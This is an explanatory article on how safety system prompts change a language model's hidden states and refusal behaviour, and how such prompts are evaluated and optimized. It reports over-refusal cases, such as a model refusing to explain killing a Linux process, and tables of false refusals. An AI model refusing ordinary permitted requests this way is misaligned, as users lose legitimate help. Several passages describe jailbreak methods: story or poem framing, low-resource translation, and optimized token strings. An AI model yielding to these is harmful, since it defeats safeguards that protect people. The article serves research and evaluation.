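# How safety prompts act inside language models and how they are optimized automatically

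## What a safety prompt is and how its effect is measured

A safety prompt is text that a developer adds to a language model's input so that the model refuses harmful requests or handles them safely. A shortened version of the prompt that Meta released with its Llama 2 chat models in 2023 describes the model as a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and continues, "Always answer as helpfully as possible, while being safe." If a user asks how to dispose of evidence after committing a crime, a chat model without a safety prompt may start listing methods. Putting the safety prompt before the request makes the same model more likely to open with words such as "I cannot" and decline.

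How much a safety prompt reduces compliance with harmful requests depends on the model, so it can't be predicted from the prompt's wording alone. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked eight small open chat models 100 harmful "How to" questions. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 complied with 27 of them without a safety prompt and with 3 when given the short one. For version 0.1 of the same model, the short prompt only reduced the number from 65 to 55.

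Researchers therefore want to know what a safety prompt changes inside the model, and whether knowing this helps them produce better prompts than a person would write by hand.

### Where safety prompts sit and why deployers use them

A chat model receives its input as one continuous text, which software assembles from a template. The text normally starts with the system prompt, which the developer or deployer sets, followed by the user's message and a marker for the start of the model's turn. Most safety prompts are part of the system prompt, but some optimized ones come after the user's message.

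Several developers have shipped safety prompts with their models. According to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Meta's official code for Llama 2 included one as the default system prompt, and Mistral's code let users turn one on with a true-or-false setting. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report in *XSTest* that Meta later withdrew its default after criticism, including their own, that the model refused too many harmless requests.

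Safety prompts range from vague to specific. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) compares loose instructions such as "prioritize safety" with instructions that name concrete conditions for declining and instructions that add a default for doubtful cases ("if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default"). A prompt used in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) lists forbidden subjects such as hacking, self-harm, theft and fraud.

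Safety prompts appeal to deployers mostly because they take fewer resources than retraining, which requires data, hardware and access to the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. A safety prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, and a deployer who rewrites a sentence of it sees the effect on the next request. Röttger and colleagues add that applications differ in their safety requirements, and that a prompt can accommodate these differences without a separate model for each application.

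Safety prompts can still make a model less useful. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) tested their chat model on MT-Bench, which rates general answer quality out of ten. The model scored 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's safety prompt and 6.38 with the longer one from Llama 2. They report that, with Mistral's prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test.

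### From tokens to a refusal

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each input token, it looks up an embedding, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers learned in training. The embeddings then pass through 32 layers. At each position in the text, every layer computes a new vector of the same size, called a hidden state, from the vector already there and information from earlier positions.

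Information travels only from earlier positions to later ones. The hidden state at the last position of the input can therefore reflect the safety prompt and the request together, and the model uses it, as the top layer leaves it, to predict the next token. Write this vector as $h$. The model multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

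$$p(\text{next token}=i)=\frac{\exp(W_i\cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(W_j\cdot h)}$$

It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the one after.

A refusal begins in this step, like any other answer. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* lists typical openings such as "I cannot", "I'm not able" and "It is not appropriate". A safety prompt changes the hidden states, which changes the probability of those opening tokens. Researchers therefore look for a refusal direction, a direction in hidden-state space along which the model becomes more likely to refuse.

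*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) presents a method for making a model refuse more or less often. The method runs a request twice, once alone and once with an extreme safety prompt, and compares the next-token probabilities to estimate which part of them reflects refusal. It then adds that part to the model's predictions to get more refusals, or subtracts it to get fewer. In the experiments, prompts stressing safety also made models refuse more harmless requests, though never all of them.

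Some answers start with a refusal and then supply what the user wanted, so the opening words alone are not a fully reliable way to count refusals automatically.

### Refusal comes from training

A safety prompt strengthens a tendency the model must already have. Meta's technical paper *Llama 2* (2023) shows how that tendency arises. When asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version of the model wrote a plausible letter from a robbed traveller. A later version, trained for safety with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer human raters prefer, replied that it could not fulfil the request. Meta's researchers also trained six variants on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus different amounts of safety data, from none to all of roughly 100,000 examples. Variants trained on more safety data scored higher on safety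 but also refused harmless requests more often.

A safety prompt acts on the associations a model learned in training, which can include mistaken ones between harmless wording and refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and treated the innocuous wording that remained as possible triggers. In the models' hidden states, harmless requests that the models refused were closer to these triggers than harmless requests that they answered.

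The results of Zheng and colleagues mostly fit this picture. Llama-2-chat, which had extensive safety training, complied with none of the 100 harmful questions even without a safety prompt. Adding the short safety prompt could not improve that result, and it raised refusals of harmless questions from 4 to 10 in 100. But Orca-2, a Microsoft model without such extensive safety training, went from answering 54 harmful questions to answering 3. A prompt can evidently work without dedicated safety training. Ordinary chat training probably contains enough examples of declining for a prompt to build on, although the experiment did not test this. Zheng and colleagues left out models with no chat or instruction training because these are poor at both answering helpfully and refusing, and they warn that without safety training, prompts "alone are far from sufficient".

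The effect of a safety prompt can also be trained into a model's parameters. In a technique called context distillation, Meta's researchers put a safety prompt in front of harmful requests, collected the safer answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the prompt.

### Hard and soft prompts

All the prompts described so far are hard prompts, which are made of ordinary tokens. Anyone who can send text to a model can use one, including customers of a commercial service who have no access to the model's parameters.

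A soft prompt consists of trainable vectors that enter the model where the embeddings of words would go. The vectors need not match any real words. For a model with embeddings of size $n$, a soft prompt of length $L$ is a table of $n \times L$ numbers, and an algorithm can adjust each of them by tiny amounts while the model stays fixed. This makes soft prompts easier to optimize than text, because calculus gives the direction in which to change every number, whereas a token can only be replaced whole. Using a soft prompt requires access to the model's internals, since the vectors must be fed in directly.

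People write hard prompts by hand, and algorithms can also search for them token by token, sometimes producing text that no person would write. An optimized hard prompt that helps a model keep refusing harmful requests under attack is called a defensive prefix or defensive suffix, depending on whether it comes before or after the user's message. Soft prompts are always optimized, though the optimization often starts from the embeddings of hand-written text.

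### Measuring two kinds of error

A safety prompt can fail in that the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. *Llama 2* counts a refusal as false only if it results from a misplaced safety concern, which excludes cases such as a model declining a video call because it cannot make one.

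In a standard example, Jiang and colleagues asked two models how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a running program. Both answered correctly without system prompts, but Llama 2 13B refused when given its own safety prompt, on the grounds that harming processes is unethical.

The invented counts below show why neither rate is enough by itself.

| Setting | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
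|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 40 | 2 |
| Prompt A | 5 | 30 |
| Prompt B | 10 | 4 |
| A model that refuses everything | 0 | 100 |

If harmful compliance is the only measure, the useless model in the last row ranks first and prompt A ranks above prompt B. Harmful requests are rare in realistic traffic, which strengthens the case for prompt B. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, prompt A allows 5 harmful answers and refuses 29,970 harmless requests, while prompt B allows 10 and refuses 3,996. Whether preventing five more harmful answers justifies about 26,000 more needless refusals depends on what those answers would enable.

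Real prompts produce the same conflict. Röttger and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 with and without a safety prompt from Mistral. The prompt raised full refusals of unsafe requests from 23.5% to 87.5%, and full refusals of safe ones from 0.8% to 9.6%. With the prompt, the model still fully answered seven of the 200 unsafe requests, so the perfect score that Mistral reported on its own set of 175 does not extend to all unsafe requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth statistically separate a prompt's effect on how well refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests (discriminability) from its effect on how willing the model is to refuse at all (criterion).

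The figures also depend on how researchers classify answers. String matching, the method that takes the least computation, searches an answer for phrases such as "I cannot". It misses unusual refusals and mistakes some other answers for refusals. For example, it counted GPT-4's reply to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 prompts and answers. String matching matched the majority verdict in 56% of cases, and the best judge, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, matched it in 90.7%.

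The measured compliance rate also depends on how answers are sampled and counted. Zheng and colleagues drew 20 answers to each harmful question and counted the question as answered if any of the 20 complied. Without a safety prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 complied with 27% of the questions under this rule, but only 207 of its 2,000 individual answers, or about 10%, complied. The stricter rule suits a setting where a user can try again.

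### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input written or optimized to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Chao and colleagues formally define the attacker's task as finding any sequence of tokens $P$ such that a judge decides that the model's answer to $P$ fulfils a given harmful goal $G$. Some jailbreaks are hand-written stories or role-plays. Testers of early Llama 2 versions found that asking for a song, story or poem reliably produced content that the model refused when they asked directly. Other attackers translate the request into a language with little training data, have a second language model rephrase it, or use an algorithm to search for a string of tokens that stops the model from refusing.

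The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests answered when a jailbreak is applied. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it for a harmful behaviour $y$, a model $f$ and $N$ attack inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. They found that merely changing the length of the answers could move the rates in earlier studies by up to 30%, so numbers from different papers are often not comparable.

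An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced it. Chao and colleagues note that jailbreaks developed against an undefended model give only a lower bound on the success rate a determined attacker could achieve against a defended one. A proper test of a safety prompt therefore uses an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense.

### The recurring test sets

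Four collections of requests supply many of the numbers in this field.

- AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), contains about 500 harmful instructions, of which many studies use only the first 100.
- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only, and covers areas such as cybercrime, weapons, misinformation and copyright.
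- JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, for example planning a fake charity and describing businesses that have misused donations.
- XSTest measures false refusal with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and adds 200 unsafe counterparts ("kill a person" for "kill a Python process").

These collections overlap. JailbreakBench took 18% of its harmful behaviours from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so good results on all three are weaker evidence than good results on three independent collections. Chao and colleagues also found duplicates and impossible tasks in many older sets. False-refusal rates depend even more on the choice of questions: Llama 2's was about 0.05% on ordinary requests and far higher on 210 that Meta's researchers had written to look dangerous. XSTest also uses questions written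 to look dangerous, so its rates do not estimate how often everyday users are refused.

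## How text placed before a query changes the model's computation

A safety prompt does not change a model's parameters, so it can affect a refusal only by changing what the model computes from the text. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. A safety prompt can therefore influence how the model processes the request and writes the answer only through attention.

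### How attention mixes the prompt into the request

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. For every position $i$, a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. (Every token has a query vector, including those of the safety prompt.) The head compares $q_i$ with the key of each position up to $i$, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the value vectors with these weights:

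$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)},\qquad t_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ determines how much the value vector at position $j$ contributes to the output $t_i$. Every earlier token contributes to $t_i$, including the tokens of the safety prompt.

Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden states of a prompt at the start of the input depend only on the prompt. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves this layer by layer. The model computes the same vectors for a safety prompt whether the user then asks about cakes or explosives. Any difference in the prompt's effect arises when the tokens of the request, and later those of the answer, attend to these vectors.

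### The effect of one added vector

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what this mixing can and can't change. In the simplest case, the text before the request is a single vector with key $k_0$ and value $v$. A request token at position $i$ pays it the attention

$$a_i=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_0/\sqrt d)}{\exp(q_i\cdot k_0/\sqrt d)+\sum_{r=1}^{i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)}$$

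For the other tokens, the numerators of the weights stay the same and the denominator grows by one term. All their weights therefore shrink by the same factor, $1-a_i$, and the new output is

$$t_i'=a_i\,v+\sum_{j=1}^{i}(1-a_i)A_{ij}\,v_j=a_i\,v+(1-a_i)\,t_i$$

The prefix adds a multiple of its own value vector and scales down everything else. An invented example with two request tokens and $a=0.3$ shows the arithmetic.

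| | Exponentiated score | Weight without prefix | Weight with prefix | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 3 | – | 0.3 | (−1, 3) |
| First request token | 5.25 | 0.75 | 0.525 | (2, 0) |
| Second request token | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.175 | (0, 4) |

Without the prefix, the head's output is 0.75 · (2, 0) + 0.25 · (0, 4) = (1.5, 1.0). With it, the output is 0.3 · (−1, 3) + 0.7 · (1.5, 1.0) = (0.75, 1.6). The first request token still gets three times as much attention as the second, and no prefix could change that ratio in this layer. Fine-tuning could change it, because fine-tuning changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

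Real safety prompts have many tokens, so $a$ is the total attention paid to all of them, and $v$ is the average of their value vectors, weighted by attention. This average can differ between requests because different words may attend to different parts of the prompt. But Petrov and colleagues found that attention was distributed over the positions of a trained prefix in nearly the same way for different real inputs.

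The total change to the output is $a(v-t)$, which depends on the request even if $v$ does not. One prompt can therefore shift the output strongly for some requests and hardly at all for others. For example, if another request token has the same original output (1.5, 1.0) but puts only 0.05 of its attention on the prefix, its new output is (1.375, 1.1), close to the original.

### Eliciting skills and creating them

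The formula suggests that a prompt is better at drawing out abilities a model already has than at adding new ones. Petrov and colleagues tested this with prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors at every layer. A soft prompt adds them only at the input. Every hard prompt is equivalent to some soft prompt, and every soft prompt to some prefix, as long as the request tokens keep the same position numbers. A prompt placed before the request therefore cannot do anything that prefix-tuning cannot.

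A transformer with one layer and one head, trained to sort digits in ascending order, got 91% of the sequences right. Retraining all its parameters to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training a prefix for descending order gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not reverse this.

Another small model was trained equally often on four tasks: sorting numbers in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two to each. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model was right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one of the tasks raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. In a model with 40 layers, a prefix of ten vectors trained to make the model sort and then add one, a combination of two tasks it already knew, reached 93%. A prefix trained for a task that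 required counting how often each number occurs reached only 1%.

A shortage of trainable parameters can't explain the prefix's failure on the counting task. In a four-layer model, a prefix reached 0%, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weight matrices, reached 92% with the same number of parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) provides related evidence from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Trained prefixes did well on the normal model, but when the model's parameters were random, they barely beat always guessing the most common answer.

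On this view, a safety prompt selects refusal from the behaviours the model learned in training, much as the prefix selected a sorting task. A jailbreak, too, could only select behaviours the model had already learned. Petrov and colleagues therefore argue that successful jailbreaks show that safety training masks harmful skills without removing them. Their argument depends on this limit, and most of the evidence for it comes from toy problems.

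### What changes over many layers

The derivation assumes that the request's vectors enter the attention block unchanged, which is true only in the first layer. After that, the prompt has already altered them. Leaving out the feed-forward networks, the score between request positions $i$ and $j$ in the second layer is proportional to

$$\big(a_i v+(1-a_i)t_i\big)^{\top}H\,\big(a_j v+(1-a_j)t_j\big)$$

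where $H$ combines the second layer's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives the original score $t_i^{\top}Ht_j$, scaled down, plus three terms that contain $v$. These terms can change which request tokens attend to each other. The feed-forward networks are nonlinear and complicate the effect further with each layer. Petrov and colleagues accept this, but they point out that a prefix still can't change $H$ itself, as fine-tuning can.

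Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that unchanged attention patterns explain why prefixes perform poorly in large models. They trained a prefix for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, took the final layer's attention among the real tokens and rescaled it to leave out the prefix. The resulting pattern differed significantly from the original model's. They show this pattern for only one example from each of two datasets, but a broader comparison found that the deviation grew with prefix length. Their finding is compatible with the derivation, which holds a layer's inputs fixed, but it means that the single-layer limit can't simply be extended to a deep model.

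Wang and colleagues instead blame a trade-off between the prefix and the input, which share a fixed amount of attention. If the request in the example above had ten times as many tokens with similar scores, $a$ would fall from 0.3 to 3/73, or about 0.04. A long user message could dilute a safety prompt in the same way, unless the model has learned to give the prompt's tokens much higher scores. Conversely, a very long prefix leaves too little attention for the request.

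Petrov and colleagues also weakened their claim about prefix-tuning, from "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in the first version to "potentially less expressive" in the April 2024 revision. Their *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function if the model has suitable weights. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is one finite transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. Both are existence results, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such weights.

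In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) give a different argument that prompting has limits. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about what kind of text comes next. A prompt can steer the model toward tasks that its training data covered, but for some other tasks no prompt is good enough and only changing the weights will help.

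Hard prompts are more limited than soft prompts because there are fewer of them. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, a hard prompt of one token can select at most $V$ behaviours. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which one soft vector can select any of the $V^V$ ways of assigning an answer token to each request token. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that hard prompts of practical length can't make a fixed model solve every task. Prompts much shorter than the task probably won't help a model that fails without them, because they have little effect on the later part of the output. This limit matters less for refusals, which usually begin with the first few tokens. Prompts much longer than the task make the model give the same answer, with high probability, to all requests of the same length that end in the same token.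 The proofs don't establish at how many tokens a safety prompt becomes too long.

### Context as an implicit weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a prompt on a token is equivalent to a change in the model's weights. Let $t$ be the attention output for a token without the prompt, $t'$ the output with it, and $U$ the first matrix of the feed-forward network. They look for a change $\Delta U$ such that the altered network, given $t$, computes what the original network computes from $t'$. This requires $(U+\Delta U)\,t=U\,t'$, and the smallest solution is

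$$\Delta U=\frac{U(t'-t)\,t^{\top}}{\lVert t\rVert^{2}}$$

The solution exists whenever $t$ is not zero. It has rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector. In the example above, $t=(1.5,\,1.0)$ and $t'-t=(-0.75,\,0.6)$. If $U$ is the identity matrix, then

$$\Delta U=\frac{1}{3.25}\begin{pmatrix}-0.75\\0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.35&-0.23\\0.28&0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

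Multiplying (1.5, 1.0) by $U+\Delta U$ gives (0.75, 1.6), the same vector that the prefix produced.

Real transformers also add $t$ to the feed-forward network's output, so an exact match needs a second correction, which adds $t'-t$ to the network's final bias. With both corrections in every layer, the equivalence holds for the whole model. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

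Later papers have extended the result. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers all positions in the text and more realistic blocks, and tests its version on linear regression. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), which shares three authors with the original paper, proves a version for blocks like those in Google's Gemma models, provided certain internal activations are not zero.

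It is less clear how much the equivalence explains. The proof doesn't depend on attention or training, so it would also hold for a recurrent network or a model with random weights. Dherin and colleagues show that the implicit weights change with each added prompt token in a form that resembles gradient descent, the standard training method, but they acknowledge that one can write any series of additive changes in that form. Their better evidence for a link with learning again comes from linear regression, where the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the updates from real fine-tuning.

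The update also depends on $t$, so a safety prompt corresponds to a different weight change at each token. Dherin and colleagues fitted one fixed weight change to many inputs, and in a single-layer model it came close to the prompt's effect on new inputs. This suggests that context distillation, which trains a safety prompt's effect into the parameters, can generally only approximate that effect.

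### Task vectors and function vectors

Adding $t'-t$ to a bias amounts to adding a vector to the hidden state. Two experimental studies had already found in 2023 that a single vector can replace a whole prompt used for in-context learning. In such a prompt, the model infers the task from solved examples, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings.

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes a typical procedure. The researchers wrote 100 prompts with 60 examples each and extracted a vector for the task from the model's hidden states at each layer. They then gave the model a new question without examples and inserted the vector at the token just before the answer. They repeated this with 100 questions to measure how accurately the model performed the task with each layer's vector.

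Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found across a range of models and tasks that the model often behaves as if it received only the question and a single vector representing the task in the examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to a small number of attention heads. Their function vectors triggered the task even in ordinary prose unlike the original examples, with strong effects in the middle layers. Adding two vectors sometimes made the model perform a combination of their tasks.

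This evidence is causal because the researchers inserted the vector and observed the behaviour, but it does not prove that every prompt works this way. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successfully formed only if the model performs about as well with it as with the examples themselves, and better than with no examples. Later researchers accept that the vectors work but have not settled how. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples, which would fit how attention averages value vectors.

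Safety prompts mostly consist of instructions and contain no solved examples. The task vector results make it plausible that a safety prompt also adds something compact to a request's hidden states, perhaps along a refusal direction. Only measurements with actual safety prompts can establish this.

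## Hidden states with and without a safety prompt

Zheng and colleagues made such measurements with three safety prompts and eight open chat models from 2023. They wanted to know why a model without a safety prompt sometimes answers a harmful request. If the model fails to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, a safety prompt would work by improving recognition. If it distinguishes them but answers anyway, the prompt would instead make refusal more likely.

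The two hypotheses predict different changes in the hidden states. If a safety prompt helps the model recognize harmful requests, the states of harmful and harmless requests should move further apart. If it only makes refusal more probable, both sets of states should move in a direction associated with refusal, and the gap between them should stay about the same. The model would then also become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

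### A matched set of questions

Hidden states reflect length, format and topic as well as harmfulness. If all the harmful requests were long commands and all the harmless ones short questions, their hidden states would differ for that reason alone. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 Turbo write pairs of "How to" questions, one harmful and one harmless, that share a verb. One pair is about how to capture someone against their will and how to capture precious moments on a family trip. Another is about how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge.

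Some of the supposedly harmless questions were ambiguous, such as how to smuggle important documents past a security checkpoint. The researchers dropped every pair whose harmless question GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, checked the remaining pairs by hand, and selected questions of similar length. This left 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, with average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens.

Each of the eight models has about 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-chat and CodeLlama-Instruct had undergone extensive safety training. The other six (Vicuna, Orca-2, two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct and two of OpenChat) mostly had not. Every model received each question without a safety prompt, with the full Llama 2 default prompt, with a slightly modified version of Mistral's prompt, and with the shortened Llama 2 prompt. With 20 sampled answers per question, this gave 16,000 answers per model. The researchers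 used string matching to find refusals of harmless questions. For harmful questions, they used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and counted every answer it rated safe as a refusal.

### From thousands of dimensions to two

Zheng and colleagues recorded the top layer's hidden state at the last token of each input. The model uses this state to predict the first token of its answer. Each hidden state is a vector of thousands of numbers, and testing 200 questions under four prompt conditions gives 800 vectors per model.

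To plot these vectors, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The method subtracts the mean vector $a$ from each of the $N$ vectors $x_k$ and looks for the direction $v_1$ of length 1 that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(v_1\cdot(x_k-a)\big)^2$$

The second component, $v_2$, maximizes the same quantity among the directions perpendicular to $v_1$. Each hidden state then has two coordinates, $g(x)=\big(v_1\cdot(x-a),\;v_2\cdot(x-a)\big)$. The calculation does not use information about which questions are harmful, so if harmful and harmless questions form separate groups in the plot, harmfulness, or something correlated with it, accounts for much of the variation.

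The researchers then used logistic regression, which fits a straight boundary between two classes of points. They fitted one boundary between harmful and harmless questions and another between refused and answered ones. For the refusal boundary, they used the share of the 20 answers that were refusals and fitted

$$p(\text{refusal})=\sigma\big(w\cdot g(x)+b\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

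The boundary is where $w\cdot g(x)+b=0$ and refusal has a probability of one half. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward higher refusal probability, so it is the estimated refusal direction. In the full hidden-state space, this direction corresponds to $w_1v_1+w_2v_2$.

If a safety prompt moves a question from $g$ to $g'$, the score inside $\sigma$ changes by $w\cdot(g'-g)$. A movement parallel to the boundary, however large, therefore leaves the estimated refusal probability unchanged. In the invented example below, $w=(1,2)$, $b=-3$, and the prompt moves both questions by $(0,2)$.

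| | Position without prompt | Refusal probability | Position with prompt | Refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (2, 0) | 27% | (2, 2) | 95% |
| Harmless question | (−3, 0) | 0.2% | (−3, 2) | 12% |

The two questions are five units apart both with and without the prompt, so the prompt has not moved them further apart. The refusal probability still rises much more for the harmful question because that question started closer to the boundary. So a prompt can look selective in a model's answers even if it moves all hidden states by the same amount.

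### What the safety prompts changed

Without a safety prompt, the hidden states of harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups, and logistic regression easily found a line between them. This was true even of models that often complied with the harmful questions, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which did so in 1,047 of its 2,000 answers.

Adding a safety prompt did not noticeably widen the gap. Zheng and colleagues also plotted the third to sixth components, where the two kinds of question were not well separated with or without a safety prompt. They concluded that safety prompts do not clearly improve the models' recognition of harm.

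All three safety prompts moved the hidden states in similar directions. The movement usually had a component along the refusal direction, most clearly for harmful questions. Zheng and colleagues took this as confirmation that safety prompts work by raising the probability of refusal.

Refusals of harmless questions also rose, as this hypothesis predicts. The table shows the percentage of harmless questions that a model refused at least once in 20 answers.

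| Model | No prompt | Llama 2 default | Mistral | Short Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 4 | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 6 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Orca-2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two models with extensive safety training had by far the most false refusals. On a second set of 100 harmless questions, collected in the same way, the default prompt raised the false refusal rate from 1% to 19% for Llama-2-chat and from 3% to 22% for CodeLlama-Instruct.

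The refusal rates are much lower when counted by individual answers. Of Llama-2-chat's 2,000 answers to harmless questions, 54 (2.7%) were refusals without a safety prompt and 112 (5.6%) with the default one. Across all eight models, the share of refusals rose from about 0.5% to 1.9%.

A safety prompt can affect refusals of harmful and harmless questions unequally. With the default prompt, Orca-2's refusals of harmful questions rose from 1,670 to 1,998 out of 2,000, and its refusals of harmless ones rose from 0 to 20. As in the invented example, the hidden states for both kinds of question could still have moved similarly.

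### Weak points in the comparison

The evidence is correlational. Zheng and colleagues observed that hidden states moved and refusals increased, but in this part of their work they did not change the hidden states directly to see whether refusals followed.

They also fitted the refusal direction to all 800 points, including those with safety prompts, which favours the result. If a prompt raises refusals and moves the hidden states for some unrelated reason, the fitted direction will tend to reflect that movement. A stricter test would estimate the direction from questions without safety prompts, then measure how far the prompts move the hidden states of other questions along it.

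In Llama-2-chat, the refusal direction is also hard to distinguish from harmfulness. The model refused every harmful question and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so a direction that separates refused from answered questions will also separate harmful from harmless ones.

The finding that the gap did not widen rests on plots of a small part of the data. The plots show only the first two components, which account for between 23% (CodeLlama-Instruct) and 55% (Llama-2-chat) of the variation in the hidden states. Each later component accounts for at most 8%, but even a small one could contain a difference that matters for refusal. The plots also cover only one layer and one token position.

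The choice of questions probably matters more. Zheng and colleagues removed ambiguous questions, and the hidden states of the rest were already easy to separate, so a safety prompt had little room to improve recognition. It could still help with requests whose harmfulness is hard to judge, and the researchers acknowledge that many real requests are of this kind.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

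Later work suggests that what researchers can learn from hidden states depends on which token position they examine. The chat template adds marker tokens after the user's message, so the last token of the message is not the last token of the input. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two positions in Llama-2-chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2-Instruct 7B.

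They computed the average hidden state $\mu_{\text{r}}$ of harmful requests that the model refused and the average $\mu_{\text{a}}$ of harmless requests that it accepted. They then looked at the exceptions, meaning harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and computed for each hidden state $h$

$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{r}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{a}})$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A positive score means that the exception resembles refused harmful requests more than accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's message, the exceptions mostly grouped by harmfulness: accepted harmful requests still resembled refused harmful ones. At the last token of the input, which is the position that Zheng and colleagues used, they grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama-2-chat this pattern appeared only in the later layers.

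When Zhao and colleagues removed the marker tokens, the models also refused fewer harmful AdvBench requests. The refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-chat.

This weakens the claim that the 2023 models had already recognized harm at the final token. The gap there between harmful and harmless questions may partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse or answer. That can't be the whole explanation, since the gap also appeared in models that answered many of the harmful questions. A hidden state can be closer to the average accepted request and still lie on the harmful side of a boundary. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety prompts, so it is unknown whether a prompt changes the hidden states at the end of the user's message, where harmfulness is clearer.

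A classifier that reads only the final token can miss unsafe requests. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examines such cases and uses the sequence of hidden states as an additional diagnostic.

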